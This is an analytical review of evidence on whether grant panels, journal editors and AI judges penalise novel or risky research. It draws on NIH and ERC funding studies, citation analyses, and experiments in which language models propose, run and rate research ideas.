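Comparing the average worth of renewed grants can mislead, because risky projects vary more. Suppose that reviewers renew every grant worth at least 5, that safe grants are worth from 4 to 6 and risky ones from 0 to 9, and that values are spread evenly within each range. Reviewers will renew half of the safe grants and 44% of the risky ones. The renewed safe grants will be worth 5.5 on average and the renewed risky ones 7, although reviewers applied the same standard to both. A fair test would compare safe and risky grants that only just won renewal, but the public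 data don't show which grants those are.

The patents also cite papers from the cycle before the renewal, so they are weak evidence of what the renewal money produced. A separate analysis of the next cycle estimates that a scientist with 88% new pairs published about 10% fewer papers than one with 60%, but that those papers received about 9% more citations in total. A panel would have to wait for citations to see this gain.

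### What renewal records leave out

A cycle counts as not renewed whether the panel turned the scientist down or the scientist never applied. The authors think most scientists did apply, because NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015 and the renewal rate in their sample that year was 35.9%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of grants. They also argue that when a scientist doesn't apply because the panel seems certain to refuse, the effect on research is much the same as a rejection.

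All the projects had won funding once. Azoulay and Greenblatt call their estimates a lower bound because first-time panels had probably removed many of the riskiest proposals and some scientists never submit theirs. They cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private funder, in which 78% said they would change their research substantially if grant agencies' demands did not constrain them. However, a first panel judges a plan, while a renewal panel also judges results, and reviewers might well be more forgiving of a risky plan than of a disappointing paper. In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggested using NIH's records of unfunded applications to check whether the penalty is present in a grant's first cycle.

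The study's most serious weakness is that it infers risk from results, so a daring project that happens to produce five good papers looks safe, while a routine one with a single bad paper looks risky. Projects that fail so badly they yield no papers drop out of the data. The reworded abstract defines risk as a choice the scientist makes beforehand, but one of the four measures, extreme outcomes, can only be known afterwards. Two other measures, pivoting and standing out, come closer to describing a choice, and they have the smaller gaps in the main estimates.

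Even when panels penalize pivoting, they may be objecting to the scientist's departure from the funded plan rather than to the risk. To test this, the paper divides the grants by how closely the original proposal resembled the scientist's earlier work. It reports a similar penalty in the half where the panel had already approved a change of direction. But the appendix table gives the same estimates and the same 101,336 cycles for that half as for the full sample. This must be an error, so readers can't verify the result.

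Finally, risk was not randomly assigned, so unmeasured differences between grants could account for the penalty. The authors ran a standard sensitivity test, which suggests that these differences would have to matter more than all the measured ones to cancel it. They still describe their findings as associations and do not claim that risk caused the penalty.

### Novel scientists at European funders

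*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examines whether the European Research Council (ERC) favours applicants with a record of novel work. The European Union founded the ERC in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. The study analysed 8,688 applications from 2007 to 2013. An applicant counted as highly novel if at least one paper from the previous five years ranked in the top 1% of its field for citing combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 14% of applicants had such a paper.

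In a simple comparison, highly novel applicants did about as well as the rest. But they did worse than applicants with similar numbers of papers, equally distinguished records and the same field, country and career stage. The researchers' estimate implies that being highly novel would lower an applicant's chance of a grant from 10%, which was close to the average, to about 7%. This penalty doesn't show up in the simple comparison because highly novel applicants were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, which panels liked.

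A strong record reduced the penalty but did not remove it. If an applicant with neither kind of paper had a 10% chance of renewal, a similar applicant with only a highly cited paper would have about a 20% chance, and one with both kinds about 15%.

Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the difference in success rates was slight and did not appear among senior applicants. She is defending her own organisation, and the 2022 paper estimates a penalty for senior applicants that is only slightly smaller than the one for early-career scientists. She is right that the researchers had seen neither the proposals nor the panels' comments. She suspects that many of the novel applicants work across disciplines and that panels organised by discipline handle such proposals badly. The ERC has dropped feasibility from the first step of its evaluation after concluding that the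 criterion disadvantaged high-risk projects.

The 2022 paper used novelty as a proxy for risk, which Azoulay and Greenblatt's results give reason to avoid. The peer-reviewed version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), refers to novelty throughout its abstract. In that version, Veugelers and colleagues find the penalty for novelty strongest for early-career applicants and those outside top institutions.

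National funders show a similar pattern. Veugelers and colleagues report that Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) found that scientists inclined towards novel research were more likely to apply to the Swiss Sinergia scheme but less likely to win. Carayol and Lanoë (2018) found that such scientists were also more likely to apply to French programmes for new research areas, but no more likely than others to get the money. A lack of applicants therefore does not explain the shortage of such scientists among the winners in either country.

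None of these studies contradicts the NIH result, since a panel can reward a grant for new topics while doubting a person whose past papers cite unusual combinations of journals. In the ERC data, early-career applicants who were rejected at the second stage went on to produce less work that was highly novel, while the winners did not cut back. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded. They may also have lacked the money and security to try something new.

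## Journal review, and what novel work later achieves

Scientists face expert reviewers again when they try to publish, but journal reviewers judge finished work rather than a funding proposal. If experts simply disliked unfamiliar ideas, novel manuscripts should do badly at journals too.

### Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined this question in *Is novel research worth doing?*, using confidential review files from two publishers. They analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the life-science journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical-science journals in 2018.

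They inferred novelty from each manuscript's references, which give a rough idea of the areas of knowledge it combines. For every pair of journals in a reference list, they counted how often that year's papers cited both, then compared this with ten simulations that shuffled the citations at random. If $o$ is the observed count, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled counts, the pair's score is

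$$z = \frac{o - m}{s}.$$

A very low score for a pair of journals usually means that scientists cite each journal often but rarely cite the two together. A manuscript that cites 30 journals has 435 pairs. Its novelty depends on the score a tenth of the way up from the lowest, and its conventionality depends on the median score. A manuscript with mostly familiar pairs and a few unusual ones can therefore rank high on both.

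The journals accepted manuscripts in the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than those in the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6). The difference is substantial relative to the overall acceptance rate of 32%.

Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They were 5.6 points more likely to send the most novel fifth of manuscripts to reviewers, and 14.5 points more likely at *Cell*. Reviewers showed no strong preference either way, although those at the physical-science journals were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel fifth. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, editors were then 7.0 points more likely to accept the most novel fifth, and 18.1 points more likely at *Cell*. In an earlier version of the study, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021) found that editors at two journals responded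 differently to novelty in the same manuscripts, which suggests that some of the preference reflects editors' tastes.

These estimates compare equally conventional manuscripts, and conventionality had a larger effect than novelty. The journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. The researchers' model adds the two estimates, which implies that a manuscript in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for conventionality would be 14 points less likely to be accepted than one with the opposite ranks. The two measures are strongly related, so manuscripts with very unusual pairs also tend to be less conventional overall. The journals were also less likely to accept manuscripts that cited a wide range of journals, another feature that goes with novelty and that the model holds constant.

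At most of the journals, the finding of "no evidence of conservatism" seems to apply to familiar work with a few unusual combinations, not to work that is unusual throughout. *Cell* was an exception, because its editors preferred less conventional manuscripts.

Missing manuscripts could also distort the results. The researchers could calculate novelty only for manuscripts they could trace to a publication, which excluded 46% of *Cell*'s rejected manuscripts but only 5% of its accepted ones. If a journal accepted 30 of 100 novel manuscripts and 30 of 100 conventional ones, and the researchers could trace 30 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 40 of the rejected conventional ones, the acceptance rates would appear to be 50% and 43%. That gap is larger than the one they reported. Novelty before review also predicted acceptance in the 2,778 *Cell* submissions for which they had the original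 files. This gives some reassurance that changes made during review don't explain the result, but all of these manuscripts had also been published somewhere, so missing manuscripts could still distort it.

### Why journals and funders might differ

Reviewers might treat novel work differently as a proposal than as a finished paper, even if they have no bias. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) model scientists who value a result for how much it changes their beliefs. A result can surprise people only if they thought it unlikely beforehand, so reviewers of the proposal will usually expect the experiment to fail.

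Suppose a surprising result would be worth 10 and a failure to find it worth 1. Reviewers give the surprising result a 5% chance, so they value the proposal at 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 and prefer a safe project worth 2. The scientist proposing it knows the subject better and thinks the chance is 40%, which makes the project worth 4.6. She may not convince a funder, but if the experiment works, she can show the result to a journal. In slides about the model, Gross explains that only review after the results are known lets investigators use their private beliefs.

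Reviewers are also likely to be more sceptical when they have less evidence. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes this pattern at the European Research Council, where applicants with very risky records lost out mainly in the first stage, when panel members saw only a CV and a brief description of the project.

Another difference is that authors choose which manuscripts to submit. A scientist whose novel experiment failed may never write it up, and one with weak results may not submit to *Cell*. Editors could then favour novel manuscripts only because the novel ones they receive are unusually good. Teplitskiy and colleagues partly address this by comparing manuscripts with equally favourable reviews. But they recorded each review only as favourable or unfavourable, and counted a request for major revisions as favourable, so manuscripts with the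 same reviews on this measure could still differ a lot in quality.

Acceptance rates also don't show how hard authors had to work to get published. Information Matters' *higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises research by Liang, Mao and Li on about 700,000 publications, which found that more novel papers took longer to process.

### The citation record of novel papers

A low score for novel work is a mistake only if the work turns out to be worth more than the score implies. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) looked for evidence of this in 15 years of citations to 661,643 papers published in 2001 across all fields.

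They measured novelty much as they later did for applicants to the European Research Council, by looking for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair adds $1 - c$ to a paper's novelty, where $c$ is the similarity between the two journals' citation patterns, from 0 to 1, so pairs of unrelated journals count most. About 89% of papers had no new pairs. Highly novel papers are again those in the top 1% of their field for novelty.

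The table compares highly novel papers with papers that had no new pairs but were similar in field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

| Citations over 15 years | Highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Average number | 16% higher |
| Dispersion | 18% higher |
| Odds of ranking in the top 1% of the field | 57% higher |
| Odds of ranking in the top tenth instead of the middle 80% | 18% higher |
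| Odds of ranking in the bottom tenth instead of the middle 80% | 15% higher |

Dispersion is $\alpha$ in the model's formula for the variance, $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the average number of citations. For well-cited papers, raising $\alpha$ by 18% increases the ratio of the standard deviation to the average by only about 8%.

The differences in odds are also small in absolute terms. If 10% of conventional papers fall in the bottom tenth and 10% in the top tenth, about 11.1% of highly novel papers fall in the bottom tenth and 11.4% in the top tenth. About 1.6% of highly novel papers reach the top 1%. Most of them, like most other papers, fall between the top and bottom tenths.

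Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first two years, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Most of their advantage came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being in the top 1% were 95% higher. In their own field, they lagged for seven years and never gained a clear lead. A panel drawn from one discipline and relying on recent citations would therefore tend to underrate them.

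Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of recent citations per paper) about 17% lower than those of journals that published comparable papers. This seems to conflict with the study of 49 journals, in which editors preferred novelty. Authors may not have submitted their novel papers to the leading journals, and the two studies measure novelty differently.

*Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of measure with experts' judgements, using 23,206 biomedical papers that experts had recommended and labelled with terms such as "new finding". When a score closely related to the one in the journal study rose by one standard deviation, papers received 7.5% more "new finding" labels and 59% more labels for a novel drug target. When Wang and colleagues' measure rose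 by the same amount, both labels became about 4% less frequent. A count of new keywords also performed badly, which is a slight reason to doubt the grant studies, although those counted new pairs of keywords.

In this comparison, the measure behind the journal results did better than the one behind the citation results. But experts may fail to recognise novelty that takes years to be appreciated, and even the better measure predicted an individual paper's labels poorly. Wang and colleagues' measure also counts a new pair only if another paper reuses it within three years. This could favour papers that attracted attention, although the team's results held when they dropped the requirement.

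### What novel grants produce

Citation studies of papers leave out projects that never produced a paper. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, instead studied 170,000 grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They scored each grant's novelty from 0 (least novel) to 1 (most novel) by comparing the topics in its summary with those of grants from the previous two years.

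Moving from 0 to 1 on the scale added an estimated 47 citations per paper for NSF grants (standard error 3.4) and 17 for NIH grants (4.6). The researchers describe this as a doubling of citations on average, which probably overstates the effect. Few pairs of grants differ by the full length of the scale, and the baseline for the doubling is the model's prediction for a hypothetical paper in a journal with no prestige from a grant with no investigators. The standard errors also treat papers from the same grant as independent. At NIH, the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of five checks with different settings.

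Some projects are missing from Wang and colleagues' study, and its 16% citation advantage for novel work would disappear if novel projects produced 14% fewer papers than conventional ones. Zhuang and Acuna found no such shortfall. In their data, the most novel tenth of grants produced about as many papers as the others, which would be surprising if novel projects often failed.

However, they studied only proposals that reviewers had approved. If panels fund novel proposals only when they are exceptionally good, the funded ones may do well even though the average novel proposal would not. The researchers say they would like evidence from unfunded projects that scientists carried out anyway.

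### The likeliest result and the average result

Reviewers could correctly predict the most likely result of each project and still choose the wrong projects. Suppose a conventional project is certain to return 10, while a novel project has a 0.1 probability of returning 150 and otherwise returns nothing, so its mean return is 15. A reviewer who scores projects by their most likely result would give the conventional project 10 and the novel one 0, whereas scoring by mean return would favor the novel one.

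For a scientist with one grant, the novel project means a 90% chance of having nothing to show. A funder that backs 20 such projects has a much better chance of some success. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

One success still isn't enough, because it returns only 150, while 20 conventional projects would have returned 200. The funder needs at least two successes to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 61%. With 100 projects, the chance of coming out ahead rises to about 88%. This advantage also depends on the projects succeeding or failing independently. If they all rely on the same untested theory, they may all fail together.

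The conclusion also depends on the chance of success. The novel project is the better choice only if that chance is above 10/150, or about 6.7%. A reviewer who thinks it is 5% will reject the project even when scoring the mean, and that estimate could easily be right. A funder would need results from roughly 150 to 200 projects to reliably distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one, and few reviewers see close to that many in a career.

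### Misjudgement or a fair discount

Published novel papers differ much less from conventional ones than the projects in this example do, which helps the case that reviewers misjudge novel work. Highly novel papers received more citations on average, so even a funder with no special interest in breakthroughs would have little reason to mark them down. Patents also cite riskier NIH grants more often, which supports the same conclusion. Reviewers could go on making this mistake because a novel project's success may be recognized years later and in a field they don't follow. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the evidence, calls peer review "probably anti-innovation".

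The case is particularly strong at the medical school, which asked its reviewers to assume that each project would succeed, so in the example they should compare 150 with 10.

The best argument that marking down novel proposals is fair is that these successes come only from work that got as far as a paper, while reviewers judge all proposals, including those that would have failed before then. The low scores at the medical school may also reflect weaknesses in novel proposals that the controls did not capture. The citation advantage also depends on how novelty is measured. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which papers with unusual pairs of medical keywords received fewer citations. That study's measure is closer than Wang and colleagues' to the one used at the medical school.

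In Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers are right both to doubt most surprising ideas before the results are in and to value the few that work out. So experts who welcome novel work at journals were not necessarily wrong to reject it as a proposal.

Bold research can also be scarce without any mistakes by reviewers. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* argues that scientists are cautious partly because nobody can reliably observe how much risk or effort went into a project. A daring experiment that failed can look much like a careless one, so it is hard to reward scientists for taking the risk.

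There is fairly good evidence that novel work does not usually fail once published. The evidence on whether reviewers underrate novel proposals is much weaker, because so few researchers have followed the rejected ones. Reviewers may also judge individual projects accurately while the funder errs by ranking them on their most likely result. In that case, the funder needs a different scoring rule rather than better reviewers.

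### Following rejected work

A funder could test the competing explanations by tracking what happened to all its proposals, including the rejected ones, and comparing novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. If the novel ones achieved more, reviewers had probably marked them down too far. If they achieved the same, the scores were about right.

Noise in the scores complicates this test. Suppose novel proposals are worth one point more on average than conventional ones, reviewers' average scores fully reflect this, and the scores have a reliability of 0.5. Among proposals with equal scores, the novel ones will still turn out half a point better on average, because a proposal's expected worth lies halfway between its score and the average for its group. The funder would therefore have to correct for reliability or use many more reviewers.

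Rejected projects that go ahead are also a selected group. The scientists who persist may be more confident than those who give up, or may have other funding. A funder could avoid this selection by supporting a few proposals at random from the whole pool, including those with poor scores. The partial lotteries in Germany and Austria don't draw from the whole pool, because reviewers screen out the weaker proposals first.

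The closest data come from finished papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews of rejected submissions. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Haining Wang (2026) followed the later citations of papers from a pool of 10,625 that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more.

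Papers chosen by average score did best. They ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, which did about as well as papers chosen at random. This is discouraging for wildcards, which also rely on a lone supporter. It also shows that reviewers' average scores are informative even among rejected papers. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, likewise found that editors and reviewers at three leading medical journals generally made good decisions, judging by the later popularity of accepted and rejected manuscripts.

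Scores that are informative overall can still be too low for novel work, and Wang did not measure novelty. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible rejected papers. Researchers could add a measure of novelty to the same data and check whether novel papers did better than their scores predicted. They would need to count citations for at least four years, because novel papers gained recognition slowly in the 2017 study.

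Evidence on rejected grant proposals is scarcer. Wang describes how one NIH institute used extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act to fund 165 grants that had missed its cut-off. These grants did not clearly differ in citations per dollar from 458 grants that had met it. The comparison suggests that proposals just below the cut-off may be worth funding, but it did not separate novel proposals from conventional ones.

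NSF's 2027 budget request proposes trials of golden tickets, which would produce results from proposals that a panel would otherwise have rejected. To learn about novelty from these trials, NSF would have to measure each proposal's novelty before funding it, and also fund some rejected proposals at random for comparison.

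## Research ideas proposed by AI and judged before they are tried

Funders seldom learn what the proposals they rejected would have achieved. This is easier to find out in AI research, because many ideas need only a computer and a few weeks of work. Researchers can ask reviewers to score a set of ideas, test all of them, and compare the scores with the results. Some have begun to do this with ideas that AI systems proposed.

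### Reviewers who rewarded apparent novelty

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared experts' ideas with those of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to write one project proposal each. All the proposals were about prompting, or how to word instructions to a language model, and each addressed one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code.

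The team matched each expert's proposal with one on the same topic from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The system wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones by comparing them in pairs. One of the researchers also picked 49 AI proposals by hand, 17 of which the system had also chosen. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time.

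Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing their source. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four per proposal, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Experts' proposals | AI proposals, system's choice | AI proposals, researcher's choice | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 | 0.73 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 | 0.85 |
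| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 | 0.64 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 | 0.10 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 | |

Reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel than the experts' proposals, whether the team counted each review, each proposal or each reviewer as one observation. The differences in feasibility could easily be due to chance. The AI proposals chosen by the system itself did not score significantly better overall than the experts' proposals, but those chosen by the researcher did in two of the three analyses.

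Novelty scores correlated strongly with overall scores, while feasibility scores hardly correlated with them at all. Si and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have paid more attention to novelty and excitement. If so, these reviewers did the opposite of those in the medical school competition, who gave the most novel proposals lower scores.

However, novelty here means the reviewer's own rating, and a reviewer who likes an idea for other reasons may also call it novel. Excitement could be a sign of such general liking. Among proposals that reviewers found equally exciting, the correlation between novelty and the overall score falls to

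$$\frac{0.725 - 0.854 \times 0.719}{\sqrt{(1-0.854^2)(1-0.719^2)}} \approx 0.31,$$

where 0.719 is the correlation between novelty and excitement. The average scores give a mixed answer too. Across all the reviews, one extra point for novelty went with about 0.7 extra points overall. The system's choices led by 0.80 points on novelty, so they should have led by almost 0.6 overall, but they led by only 0.17. The researcher's choices led by about as much as their novelty would predict, although the researcher may have picked them for other merits as well.

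The study therefore suggests that reviewers rewarded apparent novelty, but doesn't show by how much. Like the drug company's competition, it can't detect a penalty on ideas whose novelty reviewers failed to recognise. The reviewers also had no money to award, and their form asked about novelty directly. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. When the team split them into two halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea was good or bad 56% of the time, compared with 72% for papers submitted to a leading conference. The experts may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea during the study.

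### The same ideas after execution

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals from the first study. Each researcher named some preferred topics and then received a proposal at random, without learning its source. Nineteen of the proposals came from experts and 24 from the AI system. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but had to keep the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the papers and the code.

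| Average score | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The experts' final lead is less certain. It is significant for everything in the table except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but for nothing if each project counts once. Counting by project is the sounder test because reviews of the same project are related.

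Some of the drop may be due to chance. The AI ideas in the follow-up had higher initial effectiveness scores than AI ideas in general (6.00 against about 5.5), and the experts' ideas had lower ones than experts' ideas in general (4.83 against 5.10). Because the initial scores were noisy, both groups would tend to move back towards their usual averages when scored again. A complete return would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness, but only 0.1 of the 1.0-point difference for novelty, so chance can't explain the whole pattern.

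Early scores also barely predicted which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for experts' ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few projects, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction.

Si and colleagues looked for reasons in the reviewers' comments. Before execution, reviewers often scored a proposal on the assumption that its method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded but might not lead to a paper if they failed. After execution, reviewers could see how well the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned earlier. Changes made during the work, about three per project and mostly minor, explain less. Six AI ideas lost a planned study with human raters because it would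 have cost too much, but leaving out those ideas did not alter the conclusions.

So the early reviewers seem to have overrated ideas that looked new, the reverse of a bias against novelty. But the experiment compared AI authors with human ones, and the AI ideas' scores may have fallen because the ideas were vague or badly planned rather than because they were novel. A more direct test would be to check whether, among ideas from the same source, those with the highest early novelty scores fell the most in later ratings. Si and colleagues have released their data, so others could run this test.

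### AI models as judges of novelty

The 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of work. Sorting thousands of ideas requires a faster method, and developers often use another language model as the judge. In the first study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge matched the human reviewers' division of good and bad ideas 53% of the time, and two of the five judges did worse than chance. Those models were from 2024, but tests from 2026 also found problems.

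*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model reads an idea and related papers, then rates the idea's novelty. The models rarely rated an idea as unoriginal or highly novel. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports the same tendency towards middle ratings, even when the models' reasoning resembled that of human experts.

Such a judge would underrate the most novel ideas and overrate the least novel. Suppose an idea's true novelty is $n$ on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge gives it

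$$3 + 0.4(n-3).$$

The most novel idea gets 3.8 instead of 5, and the least novel gets 2.2 instead of 1. The order is still right, so a developer can use the scores to tell which of two ideas is more novel. But adding the novelty score to an accurate feasibility score gives novelty less than half the weight it should have.

Other tests found the opposite error. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), AI judges rated research questions written by AI models as highly novel and strongly preferred them to questions from real papers. Experts in the field disagreed, and found the questions from real papers broader and less obvious. In the first study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, human experts had also rated AI-written ideas as more novel.

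The direction of the error may depend on how the developer words the request. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested judges built on six models and found that changes to the set-up, such as telling the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, reversed more than half of its verdicts on the same pairs of ideas. Accuracy varied by more than 50 percentage points. When judges are this unstable, a preference for or against novelty in one test is weak evidence of how the same model would behave elsewhere.

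Studies of finished papers find only weak patterns. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that human reviewers' scores correlated at −0.10 with a measure of novelty, while most models' scores correlated at 0.04 to 0.10. The largest of these correlations would account for about 1% of the variation in scores. Both people and models gave somewhat lower scores to disruptive papers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. A reviewer who neglects novelty does not necessarily mark down novel papers, but gives authors little reason to attempt them.

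### Approving too readily, or hardly at all

An AI judge could also harm novel work by misjudging whether a plan is sound. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' scores, and kept only papers on which the reviewers broadly agreed. Twelve models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

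| Instructions to the model | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

With standard instructions, the models approved most of the proposals they read. Stricter instructions made them reject most of the proposals, but on average they became no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones (last column). Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict instructions.

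The conference's reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so some of the flaws they saw may not have been visible in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The benchmark deliberately leaves novelty out, so it doesn't show whether strict instructions disadvantage novel proposals the most.

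Models also often disagree with experts about which of two proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals, discuss disagreements with a partner and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear and confident preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. Chance would give 50%, and the team estimates that another researcher would reach 77%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points.

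Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Directness is easy to check from the text alone, but the value of an unusual approach often isn't. A judge that gives directness too much weight might favour approaches that are easy to assess without marking down novelty itself.

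### Small experiments that agents chose for themselves

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, used AI models to propose experiments, carry them out and judge them. Six recent models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. One run failed, leaving 415 experiments. Before each experiment was tried, the model that proposed it stated what numerical result would count as a success and estimated the probability of achieving it. The model also ranked each set of five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate AI system then attempted all 415, including those ranked last, and completed 412.

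Three AI auditors checked the work, and two models searched for earlier work. By their verdicts, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Kanke also asked all six models to read each paper and list ten follow-up experiments they would propose, and 44% of the experiments matched something on these lists. After the study, three AI reviewers classified 66% of the completed experiments as building on the original paper, 24% as checking one of its claims and 5% as opening a new direction.

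The reviewers also estimated how many of ten researchers would have thought of each experiment. According to their answers, 126 experiments went beyond the paper in a way that few or none of the ten would have listed. Of these non-obvious experiments, 73 (58%) were sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 (42%) of the others. The comparison mixes strong and weak models, and Kanke claims only that the non-obvious experiments did at least as well. The results predicted for the non-obvious experiments occurred less often than those predicted for the others.

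Two of OpenAI's models proposed most of the non-obvious experiments, and two of Anthropic's proposed few.

| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 140 | 135 |
| Non-obvious and beyond the paper | 84 | 17 |
| Success required a confidence bound to pass the threshold | 122 | 5 |
| Predicted result occurred, among sound experiments | 25% | 52% |
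| Reviewers recommended a larger study | Less often | More often |

The last row may reflect a novelty penalty. The reviewers recommended larger studies more often for the models whose ideas they had found more obvious, even though non-obvious experiments were at least as likely as obvious ones to be sound, valuable and new.

But the two pairs of models differ in more than novelty, because the OpenAI models set stricter tests for their own proposals. For example, an improvement of 6 points with a margin of error of 3 passes a threshold of 5 if the test uses the estimate, but fails if it uses the lower bound, 3. Kanke told the reviewers to ignore whether the predicted result had occurred, so the stricter tests should not have counted against the OpenAI models directly.

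Kanke's instructions did not allow reviewers to recommend a larger study if they found the evidence inconclusive. Among sound experiments, the evidence was clear enough to allow a recommendation in about 65% of the OpenAI models' cases and 76% of the Anthropic models'. That difference alone would produce fewer recommendations for the OpenAI models, even if reviewers were indifferent to novelty. The reviewers had also seen the results, so they were not judging untested ideas. A better test would compare how often reviewers wanted to extend obvious and non-obvious experiments by the same model with equally clear evidence.

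### Rankings made before the results

The models ranked the proposed experiments before they were run, which is closer to what a grant reviewer does. Kanke gave each of the six models the original paper and the five proposed experiments, without naming the model that had proposed them. The models ranked obvious follow-ups higher and put a non-obvious experiment first less often than chance would predict.

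This looks more like a novelty penalty, although it may partly reflect the order of the list. The proposing models tended to write their obvious ideas first. Of the first experiments, 61% matched the lists of follow-ups, compared with 35% of the fifth. The judges ranked the first experiment highest 39% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. If they read the experiments in the order they were written, a habit of favouring whichever came first would also lower the ranking of non-obvious ideas. Shuffling each list before judging would separate the two explanations.

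Whether the judges were wrong depends on the measure. Non-obvious experiments passed the combined test of soundness, value and newness at least as often as obvious ones. But when the auditors ranked each set of five by the value of the finished work, they, like the judges, placed obvious follow-ups higher. They also favoured experiments whose predicted results had occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. With computing limited to 45 minutes, as in this study, a safe experiment may well yield clearer evidence without being the better start to a long project.

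The early judgements were somewhat informative. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the predicted result occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The proposing models scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such results occur. Their top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, almost twice as often as expected by chance. Picking the experiment they wrote first would have worked about as well.

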